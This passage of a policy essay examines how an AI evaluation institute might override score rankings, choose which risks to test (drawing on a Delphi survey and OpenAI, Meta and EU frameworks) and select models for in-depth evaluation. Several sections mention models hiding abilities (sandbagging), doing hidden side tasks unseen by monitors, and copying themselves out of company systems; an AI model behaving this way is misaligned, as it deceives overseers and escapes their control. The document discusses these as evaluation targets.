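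Someone outside the panel with the right clearance has to read the full record and have the power to reject the override, because partial publication doesn't show that the secret reason was good. The institute should also publish what share of its overrides rest on secret reasons, because a rise could mean that panellists are using secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

### The model that loses its place

Promoting one model always displaces another, but the discussion can easily focus on the one moving up. Someone who has heard about the hospital speaks for E, while nobody speaks for C because nobody has any news about it. The chair should put the question as "E instead of C" and ask one panellist to argue for C.

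The strength of evidence that E needs depends on the value of testing C. Suppose testing E is worth 8 units if the hospital story is true and 2 if it is false, while testing C is worth 5. If q is the chance that the story is true, E deserves the place when

8q + 2(1 − q) > 5

The panel therefore has to be more than 50% sure that the story is true. If testing C were worth 7, the panel would have to be more than 83% sure. A rumour might be enough in the first case but not in the second, though calling the hospital to check would be better in both.

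The panel also has to explain why E should pass D, which ranks between C and E, and why C should lose its place instead of A or B. The panel should normally drop the lowest-ranked of the selected models. Otherwise, a panel with a good reason to add E could use that reason to drop a model it wanted to avoid.

### Whether adding a model should be easier than removing one

There are good arguments for making it easier to add a model than to remove one. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than wasting a test. Mistaken removals are also harder to discover than mistaken additions. And developers who lobby the institute will more often want to avoid testing than to get it.

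When the number of places is fixed, however, adding E means removing C, so the panel needs a single standard of evidence for the swap. The standards for adding and removing can differ only when the institute has a spare place to fill or wants to leave one empty. In those cases, removing a model should require stronger evidence than adding one.

It matters more who supplied the facts and who gains from them. If C's developer claims that C is too weak to be worth testing, the panel should check the claim independently. It should be just as careful if a rival claims that C is dangerous.

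The NRC has no fixed number of places, and it requires the same approvals for raising and lowering oversight. Of the 23 deviations on its list, 17 raised oversight and 6 lowered it. The list doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the Action Matrix was too lenient more often than too strict, or whether officials found it easier to approve caution.

### How NRC approves and records deviations

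A deviation begins in the regional office that oversees the plant, whose staff know the plant best but can't approve the deviation themselves. They write a memorandum that sets out the plant's problems, the actions the Action Matrix requires, the actions they propose instead, and their reasons. The head of the region sends this to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, who must agree to it. The executive director for operations, NRC's most senior staff official, then makes the final decision and informs the commissioners.

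NRC sends the plant's operator a letter with the signed memorandum attached, then makes both public, apart from any sensitive information. NRC also publishes conditions for ending some deviations. At Seabrook, for example, the operator had to complete its commitments on the concrete, and NRC had to be satisfied that the structures would remain sound.

Afterwards, headquarters and the regional office have to write down what caused the deviation and whether the rules should change. They must give reasons even if they recommend no change. An AI institute should copy this requirement, because it prevents staff from unthinkingly treating a gap in the rules as an exception.

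The NRC also forbids using a deviation to change a plant's column. The column still reflects the findings, and only the response changes. In 2015, however, the NRC approved a deviation that moved the Monticello plant to column 2 instead of column 4. The current rule is better. If an AI institute keeps C ahead of E in its published ranking and explains why it tested E anyway, readers can see both the scored ranking and the panel's decision.

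NRC's procedure has two weaknesses as a template for AI evaluation. The memorandum doesn't have to state what inspectors will give up to spend more time at one plant, so an institute with a fixed number of evaluation places would have to add that requirement. NRC's list records why it approved most of the deviations, but not whether they turned out to be right. An institute that has access to a model for only three weeks would also need a faster process, such as a single approval by a director who doesn't sit on the panel.

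### How lenders track overrides

Banks also override scores, and they make enough decisions to learn from the aggregate data. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* calls an override *low-side* when the lender treats an applicant better than the score recommends, and *high-side* when the lender treats the applicant worse. An upward override of an AI ranking is like a low-side override, because it gives an in-depth evaluation to a risk or model that scored too low to get one.

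Most large consumer lenders automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, then send borderline applications to staff, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They therefore don't rely on overrides for close cases. An AI institute could similarly let its panel choose freely among models within 0.4 of the cut-off and write a full record only for changes beyond that, since a one-point disagreement between raters can move a total by up to 0.4. If the cut-off is 6.7, midway between C and D, then B, C and D fall inside the band, and E, at 6.2 after the correction to its reach, is just outside it.

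The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, publishes a credit card manual for bank examiners with a chapter on scoring that dates from 2007. In that chapter, the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off and prevents managers from measuring how well the score works. Examiners check how many overrides a bank makes and of what types, whether managers review them, and how they affect the quality of its loans. The FDIC accepts that the override rate may rise for a time after a bank adopts a new scoring system, until people trust it. A new AI institute should expect the same, but the rate should fall as staff improve the score.

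Official guidance to banks on overrides has become thinner. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told banks to review how their overrides performed, and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had found. The OCC withdrew that bulletin in April 2026, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* reproduces, sets no enforceable standards and doesn't mention overrides. It does advise banks to consider changing a model if its results persistently miss expectations.

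There is no established limit on the number of overrides. An answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, repeats a rumour that examiners look for possible discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of scores, but adds that this limit isn't in the examiners' written procedures. For an institute with three places, a 10% limit would rule out any swap.

The reasons for overrides are more informative than the rate. Suppose an institute fills 36 places over three years and overrides the ranking for nine of them, a rate of 25%. If five of the nine overrides added a model because someone was about to start using it, the score probably needs a criterion for timing. If six removed models from the same developer, someone should find out why. Neither pattern would be visible in a single round, so staff should log the reason for each override, who proposed it, and which models it added and removed.

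### Daniels and Sabin's conditions

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health insurer could fairly refuse to pay for a treatment when people disagree about the principles for rationing. They argued that people who can't agree on principles may still accept a decision if the procedure behind it is fair, and proposed four conditions for a fair procedure.

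The *publicity* condition requires decisions and the reasons for them to be public. Under the *relevance* condition, the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources. The *revision and appeals* condition gives people a way to challenge a decision and requires decision-makers to reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear. The *enforcement* condition requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the other three are met.

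All four conditions can apply to overrides. Under the publicity condition, a developer whose model gained or lost a place should be able to read the reason. Secret reasons breach this condition, so someone outside the organisation needs to read them. The relevance condition allows a reason like "a hospital will decide in six weeks" but not "the minister dislikes this company". Testing may start before an appeal can be heard, so a successful appeal may have to count in the next round. The director who approves overrides can provide some enforcement, but an outside auditor would be more independent.

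These conditions make an override fairer, but not necessarily better. People can also disagree about whether a borderline reason is relevant. Some fair-minded people would accept "the public is worried about this model" as a reason, because an institute needs public trust, while others would call it pressure. Two panels could satisfy all four conditions and still choose different models.

### A completed record

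The record below is for an invented decision to promote E over C. It uses the original weights, but B is a major new model here, not a minor update as in the earlier example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Evaluate E in depth instead of C. The published ranking stays the same. |
| Corrections made first | Staff raised E's reach from 2 to 4 because of the hospital. Its total rose from 5.6 to 6.2. |
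| Scores after correction | A 7.2, B 7.0, C 6.8, D 6.6, E 6.2, F 3.3. The score alone selects A, B and C. |
| Reason | A hospital plans to install E in six weeks, and no criterion measures how soon somebody must act on a result. E also uses a looser version of C's safeguards, so testing it will reveal something about C. |
| Evidence | The signed contract, a letter in which the hospital agrees to wait for the results, and an engineer's comparison of the two sets of safeguards. |
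| What the score already counts | The number of patients (reach) and the lack of safeguard tests (doubt). The panel gave neither any extra weight. |
| Why C loses its place, not A or B | C's developer won't release it until after the next round. A and B come out next month and share no safeguards with E. |
| Why E passes D | Nobody has to make a decision about D before the next round, and D shares no safeguards with the other models. |
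| What the institute gives up | An in-depth test of C's new capabilities, on which it scores 8 against E's 5. Staff will run automated tests on C this month. |
| Best argument against | C's developer could bring its release forward. The panellist who argued for C wanted a written commitment on the date, and the institute has now received one. |
| What would reverse the decision | The hospital postpones installation until after the next round, or C's developer brings its release forward. |
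| Vote and approval | Five to two. The director, who is not on the panel, approved it the same day. |
| Withheld from publication | The hospital's name and the technical details of the safeguards. An outside reader with clearance has seen both. |
| Change to the rule | This is the second override this year because of an imminent decision. Staff will draft a criterion for timing and try it on the last four rounds. |
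| Follow-up in six months | Staff will check whether the hospital waited for the results and acted on them, and whether the weaknesses found in E's safeguards also appeared in C's. |

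## Choosing which AI risks to evaluate in depth

An institute has to decide which risks to build tests for before it can choose between models such as C and E. In a survey published in June 2026, experts compared 24 AI risks, and the results are probably the closest thing to a ready-made ranking. Developers and the EU instead write down what kinds of risk qualify.

### How experts rated 24 risks

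*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and the experts could revise their answers between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Level 3, "substantial", meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Level 5, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable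 damage to something like democracy.

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that companies and governments do nothing new to reduce AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
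| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" means harm from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving people or copying itself, whether through misuse or by accident. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both categories. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

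The average severities are too close to rank these five risks. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and ranking by them moves competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth. The table leaves out AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that people didn't intend, but experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information.

The two measures give different results because an average can obscure the chance of the worst outcomes. Suppose experts give one risk a 5% chance of negligible harm, 15% of minor, 30% of substantial, 25% of severe and 25% of catastrophic harm. They give another risk a 10% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial, 40% of severe and 10% of catastrophic. Both average 3.5. But if severe harm costs $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected loss is about $25 billion from the first risk and $10 billion from the second.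 The average doesn't reflect this difference because the step from severe to catastrophic counts the same as the step from negligible to minor. An institute meant to prevent disasters should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe.

Even on that measure, the confidence intervals around the experts' answers are too wide to rank the first four risks reliably. Dangerous capabilities scored 8.7 points higher than false information, and another sample of similar experts would probably also rate dangerous capabilities higher.

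Another problem, which more raters wouldn't fix, is that different people rated different risks. If cybersecurity specialists are more pessimistic than privacy specialists, cyberattacks will rank above loss of privacy even if the two are equally dangerous. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The ranking would stay the same if everyone exaggerated equally, but nobody knows whether they did.

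### Severity and concern

The survey also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and the experts had no shared list of top priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

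The risk "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 8th on the list for concern but 20th on the list for severity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study team's summary, defines it as trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence". People who treat a chatbot as a close friend are one example.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Risks outside people's own field may come to mind easily because they are in the news or part of daily life, or the experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The scale covered ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Neither mental health nor personal relationships was one of the ten, although the descriptions of intangible harm mentioned wellbeing.

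If the first explanation is right, the institute should trust the severity ranking, but if the second is right, that ranking leaves out much of what makes overreliance harmful. Comparing the survey's two lists can't show which is right, because only people who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, while everyone answered the question about concern.

The data are public, however, so an institute could look at the people who answered both questions. If many of those who rated overreliance as mild also put it in their top three, the scale is probably missing something. If overreliance ranks high for concern mostly because of people who didn't rate its severity, the first explanation is more likely. This check would take an analyst perhaps a day, much less time than building the wrong tests.

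A risk can also rank low because the survey had no proper way to rate it. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harm to people and their institutions. Experts found the question hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant, so an institute should treat it as unrated.

### Using the survey to choose tests

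The survey is useful for checking whether an institute's list has a large gap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" are both in the top five for severity and for concern, so an institute that tested for neither would need a very good reason.

Power centralization is also in both top fives, but testing a model would reveal little about it because it depends on who owns the most powerful systems and how governments regulate them. The same goes for competitive dynamics. These risks may deserve a lot of research, but an evaluation institute isn't the best place for most of it.

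The categories are also too broad to determine which test to build. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot. An institute that accepts the category as a priority still has to choose between them without help from the ratings.

The most important omission is that Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily people could reduce each risk or which safeguards would work. The closest they came was a second set of ratings, which assumed that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. It stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

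These falls don't measure tractability. Saeri and colleagues point out that the biggest falls may have occurred where experts thought safeguards would work best, where safeguards were already on the way, or where the chance of catastrophe was highest to begin with. Experts may also have had different policies in mind, since the survey described the efforts in a single sentence.

Even a good measure of tractability wouldn't show which tests are worth running, because people may already know how to reduce a risk and have enough evidence to start, as with the unsafe bridge. To estimate the value of a test, the institute would have to ask its own panel what is still unknown about each risk, whether testing a model could reveal it, and who would act on the result.

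The survey helps a little with the last question. Experts assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much less to users and the public. Test results should therefore usually go to developers and governments first, although those responsible may still ignore them.

The experts' disagreements may be more useful than their averages. The experts differed most over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with few past cases to learn from, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. If a model test could narrow such a disagreement, that is a reason to evaluate the risk, as it is with a gap between specialists and forecasters.

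### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI decides which risks to track by applying conditions instead of adding up scores. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out how the company prepares for severe harm from its models. The April 2025 version tracks three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI justifies these choices with five conditions:

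- The risk is plausible.
- It is measurable.
- It is severe.
- It is "net new", which means roughly that people couldn't already cause the same harm as easily without advanced AI.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable", so its effects are either immediate or impossible to undo.

These conditions require judgement because none has a numerical threshold for passing. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews proposed changes to the framework.

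Under OpenAI's rule, a risk has to meet all five conditions, so one that could kill millions stays off the list if nobody knows how to measure it. A weighted sum would let extreme severity compensate for poor measurability. OpenAI's rule makes sense for a list of commitments, because a company can't promise to act at a certain level of danger if it can't tell when a model reaches it. The rule is less suited to deciding what to research. A risk may be hard to measure because nobody has paid for a good test, and leaving it off the list makes it less likely that anyone will.

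OpenAI partly avoids this problem by keeping a second list of "research categories", such as nuclear and radiological risks, and sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). It studies these without giving them the full treatment of a tracked category.

The same critique of the framework faults OpenAI for giving low priority to 21 of the 24 risks in MIT's repository. That number makes OpenAI's list look worse than it is. Several of the 21 are social problems, such as job losses, that a developer can't assess by testing one model. OpenAI's three categories also all fall under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. Of the five risks that the surveyed experts rated most severe, they gave these two the highest chances of catastrophe. A better criticism would name a risk that OpenAI could test for but doesn't.

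### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion, for example, was a separate tracked category in OpenAI's first framework but is not in the April 2025 version. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by using its Model Spec (a document that describes how its models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

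There is a reasonable case for this decision. An influence operation needs believable accounts, an audience and a way to reach it in order to succeed, and a laboratory test leaves out most of these. Investigators who study real misuse may therefore learn more than evaluators who test a model before its release. And if OpenAI would restrict political campaigning whatever a test found, the test would not help it decide whether to do so.

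But a test could change other decisions. If a new model were far more persuasive than the last one, OpenAI could train it to behave differently, limit who can use it, or assign more investigators. Investigations of misuse start only after people have access to the model. A ban on campaigning also doesn't address a model that shifts people's political views in ordinary conversations without being asked to.

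Persuasion may be measurable too. Researchers can ask people for their views before and after they talk to a model, and compare the change with what a human persuader achieves. Severity and speed are harder conditions for persuasion to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that slowly changed how a country votes might never meet that definition.

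The dispute over persuasion is therefore partly about values. The experts in the Delphi study could count damage to democratic norms as catastrophic, and disinformation and influence came third among their concerns. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, injuries and financial losses. No persuasion experiment can show which definition is right, and a company that drops a risk because it falls outside its definition should say so.

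As a compromise, OpenAI could run a short persuasion test on every major model and evaluate in depth only those that do much better than their predecessors. It would then have a warning if models became much more persuasive, without using weeks of specialist time on each release.

### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice can't leave manipulation out. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models, and Appendix 1 specifies four that they must always assess:

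- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. A developer has to assess the Code's four risks however low it would have ranked them. This stops a company from dropping an inconvenient risk, but regulators have to keep the list up to date. Otherwise, developers would have to keep assessing a risk that was no longer worth testing.

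For everything else, the Code requires a structured search. Developers consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what they know about their own model, similar models and past incidents. The appendix's examples include public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Developers then decide which of these risks are systemic.

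Slow harms can also qualify more easily under the Code, which treats speed and irreversibility as making a risk more likely to be systemic but requires neither. Emotional dependence on chatbots could therefore qualify under the Code and still fail OpenAI's fifth condition. The developer makes the first decision about whether it qualifies, and a company that wants a short list of risks has wide latitude to argue for one.

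### Meta's list of risks it can't measure yet

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, has four conditions that closely resemble OpenAI's. A risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta counts a risk as plausible only if its staff can define a scenario they could simulate, which is nearly the same as having a separate condition for measurability.

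The framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, since the update, loss of control. Loss of control is hard to test because nobody can list all the harms it might cause. Meta's staff reasoned that many routes to disaster require some safeguard to fail first, so they look for signs that a model could defeat the safeguard. They started with two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. For example, they test whether a model can carry out a hidden side task while doing the job it was given. An institute could use the same approach for other risks whose final harm is too distant or vague to measure.

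Meta also names four outcomes that it thinks deserve investigation now, although it can't yet measure them well enough to include them in the main framework:

- **Nuclear and radiological harm.** Meta thinks access to materials is a bigger obstacle for attackers than expert knowledge, so it is still discussing with specialists whether and how to test for this.
- **Harm from machines that AI controls**, such as swarms of drones.
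- **Loss of human oversight**, as people come to depend on AI systems and lose the skills to check them.
- **Loss of containment**, for instance if a model copies itself out of the company's computers.

Meta suggests a first test for the risk that a model could do damage with machines such as drones. If the model can't fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture, Meta may conclude that it couldn't do much damage with real drones. A simple test like this could rule out most models and show when a full evaluation has become worthwhile.

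This is better than leaving out a risk that nobody can measure, because researchers can see which tests are missing. However, Meta reviews the framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for developing the tests, so an outcome could stay on the "emerging" list through many reviews. An institute that copies the idea should give each such risk a budget, a person in charge and a date for deciding whether to build a full evaluation.

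The table compares how the three sets of rules treat some of the risks discussed here.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Meta (April 2026) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Included | Required |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement tracked, other parts under research | Partly included, partly emerging | Required |
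| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Emerging | Required |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped | Not included, apart from large-scale fraud | Required |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Not tracked | Not included | Developer decides |
| Concentration of power | Not tracked | Not included | Developer decides |

All three agree on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks. These risks may be the most worth testing, but the agreement is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because companies read each other's frameworks, and OpenAI's conditions reportedly drew on Meta's.

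### Whether developers explain what they leave out

Any list of risks has to leave some out, and outsiders can only judge the omissions if the developer gives its reasons. Stelling and colleagues checked whether developers gave such reasons when they rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise decisions about them. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

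One criterion is whether a developer justifies and documents its decisions to exclude risks. For a high score, the developer must either cover all the main risks or justify each omission strongly, for example with published research or the views of named outside experts. It earns further credit for saying what would make it start monitoring an excluded risk. The table shows the scores on this criterion, on coverage of known risks, and overall.

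| Developer | Explains exclusions | Covers known risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 75% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 11% |
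| Naver | 0% | 25% | 10% |

OpenAI did best because it published its five conditions, but it lost marks for not explaining which of them the excluded risks fail to meet. Cohere explained that it left out nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because studies of these dangers use immature methods. That is a good reason to distrust the studies' results, but also a reason to develop better tests.

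Google DeepMind's 10% score for exclusions is puzzling. Stelling and colleagues say it is the only developer that covers all four risk areas they looked for, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control further. Under their written rule, that should earn a high score, because Google DeepMind has few exclusions to explain. The criterion makes up 5% of the overall score, so raising the 10% to 90% would add four points and put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The raters may have had a reason that the rule doesn't mention, but the example shows that one judgement can change the order of developers with similar scores.

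The ratings have other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company that does careful work without describing it there scores badly, and one that breaks its promises can score well. They checked whether a process exists but not whether it is good. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Some scores are out of date. Meta's is based on its earlier framework, so it doesn't reflect the list of emerging outcomes.

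The broad finding is still convincing because it doesn't depend on small differences between scores. Only three of the twelve developers scored above 10% for explaining what they leave out. None scored above 10% for having a way to discover new kinds of risk before release, so a danger that isn't on anyone's list could easily go untested. Meta has taken a first step in its update by promising workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes.

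An evaluation institute could do better with little extra work by publishing a short entry for each risk it decides not to evaluate in depth. For overreliance, it might write that specialists ranked the risk 20th for severity but a wider group of experts ranked it 8th for concern. It could add that staff will run every major model through a quick test for emotional dependence, and that the panel will reconsider if a model does much worse than earlier ones or if doctors start reporting serious cases. Critics would then know which evidence to challenge.

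## Choosing which AI models to evaluate in depth

Once an institute has built tests for the risks on its list, it has to decide which models to run them on. It can run quick tests on nearly all of them, but its experts can spend weeks on only a few. The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU and some developers all start with a simple measure and then apply judgement. They differ in who makes that judgement and in what that party gains by not evaluating a model in depth.

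### The UK institute's three tiers

In October 2024, UK AISI was choosing to evaluate the models it expected to be most capable, based partly on the computing power used to train them. Its staff said they aimed to develop a better method for finding models with worrying jumps in capability.

They were also piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier sends the model to the next.

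| Tier | What evaluators do | What sends a model there | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | Selection for testing | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | Light tests suggest the model beats earlier ones in an area of concern | One to two weeks |
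| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | A significant jump in capability, or worrying results at the standard tier | Several weeks |

Working through the three tiers in order is a sensible way to ration specialists, but evaluators rarely have time to do it. Suppose they get a model three weeks, or 15 working days, before its release. If the light tests take three days and the standard ones take five to ten, two to seven days remain for expert work that needs several weeks. They would have to start the expert work before the results from the first two tiers came in, and so use judgement to choose the model.

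To get round this, UK AISI was considering doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. It said how to define "similar" was an open scientific question.

Whether a model deserves in-depth evaluation can also change after release, so a model that the light tests cleared may need expert attention later. UK AISI listed several reasons to test a model again, such as a major update, a new tool like web search, or an outside discovery that lets users get more out of it.

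### How often quick tests miss a dangerous model

UK AISI's scheme works only if the light tests rarely clear a model that the expert tests would have flagged. In 2024, UK AISI didn't know how often such false negatives happen and called this a key open question.

The miss rate is hard to measure because evaluators have to test many cleared models in depth to find the dangerous ones. Suppose 100 models arrive and ten have a dangerous capability. The light tests flag eight of those ten, along with 18 harmless models. That leaves 74 cleared models, two of them dangerous. Evaluators picking at random would have to test 51 of the 74 in depth to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two. That is nearly twice as many as the 26 models the light tests flagged.

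To measure the light tests' miss rate, staff need dangerous models that they learned about from another source, such as an incident or another evaluator. Rerunning the tests on models already known to be dangerous would be cheaper, but it could make the miss rate look too low. In the example, staff know about only the eight dangerous models that the light tests flagged. The tests would flag all eight again, so the miss rate would look like zero when it is really 20%.

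An institute could check how well its light tests catch hidden abilities by running an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide what they can do and another team tries to identify them. The AI Security Institute has used such a game to evaluate ten methods of detecting hidden abilities, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts. The result would be only a rough guide, because a model deliberately trained to hide an ability may be easier or harder to catch than one that hides it for other reasons.

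Evaluators can miss fewer dangerous models by setting a lower bar for further testing. Suppose a lower bar catches nine of the ten dangerous models but also flags 36 harmless ones. Then 45 models go to the standard tier instead of 26, so the institute does 19 to 38 more weeks of standard testing to find one more dangerous model. The extra testing could be worthwhile if that model might help with a biological attack, but probably not if it gives poor legal advice.

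More computing power during the test would also help. The AI Security Institute has reported that raising the usual limits on an AI agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. A quick test with little computing power could therefore clear a model that would be useful to a determined attacker who could pay for more.

### What the institute has tested since

The institute doesn't appear to have published the better selection method it hoped for, as its index lists no post about one up to late October 2026. The closest is optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power during an evaluation but doesn't help decide which models to evaluate.

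The institute's recent work suggests it now looks well beyond the most capable general models. In July 2026 it joined CAISI, its American counterpart, in testing the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. They found it trailed the leading closed American models. Another study found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute has also studied open-weight models that work with proteins, which a search for the best general-purpose systems would miss.

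There is a good case for testing an open-weight model even when it is some months behind the best closed models, because its developer can't recall it and users can strip out its safeguards. If an open model will soon match the hacking skills of today's best closed ones, defenders need to know how many months they have. A ranking based only on capability jumps would place such a model low, even though the test results could change what defenders do.

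Capability jumps are also becoming harder to measure because models can now complete the hardest tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed the institute's hardest simulated attack on a company's network. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. Evaluators can still compare how long successful models take, but a pass no longer shows how far one model exceeds another. The institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". An institute that gives weight to capability jumps has to keep building harder tests, or the top models it evaluates will all get the same score.

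### The EU's threshold and its exceptions

The EU starts from training compute, which developers can estimate before any test. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is 100 times the 10²³ operations that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, helps to identify a general-purpose model. The extra duties apply to open-source models too.

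The EU is choosing which developers have to assess their models thoroughly, usually with outside evaluators if they follow the Code of Practice. UK AISI uses its tiers to choose which models its own staff will test.

People can then override the threshold in either direction, under rules set out in *Article 52* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that this can happen before training is complete.

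With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". Accepting that argument would be a downward override. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that the developer has to make the case. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model keeps its status.

An upward override is a designation. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are:

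- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- the results of capability tests
- the model's reach among businesses
- the number of registered users.

The annex has no weights or formula for combining the criteria, so the Commission has to use judgement. None of the criteria measures how well a model's safeguards work, which is an important omission. Model E in the invented example would have little chance of designation because it has modest capabilities and few users, even though nobody has examined its safeguards. The Commission can amend the criteria, and adding one on the state of a model's safeguards would be worthwhile.

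The Act makes it harder to remove a model than to add one, since a developer has to show that its model is exceptional. That is reasonable, because the EU has no fixed number of models to designate. However, reassessment is slow. The developer of a designated model has to wait six months before it can ask the Commission to reassess, and may have replaced the model by then. It also has to give new reasons for the request.

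By early December 2026, the Commission didn't appear to have announced any designations, successful challenges or alerts from the panel. The system is new, so this is little evidence of how the overrides will work. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but no list seems to be available yet. Without it, outsiders can't tell which models the threshold has caught or check whether the exceptions make sense.

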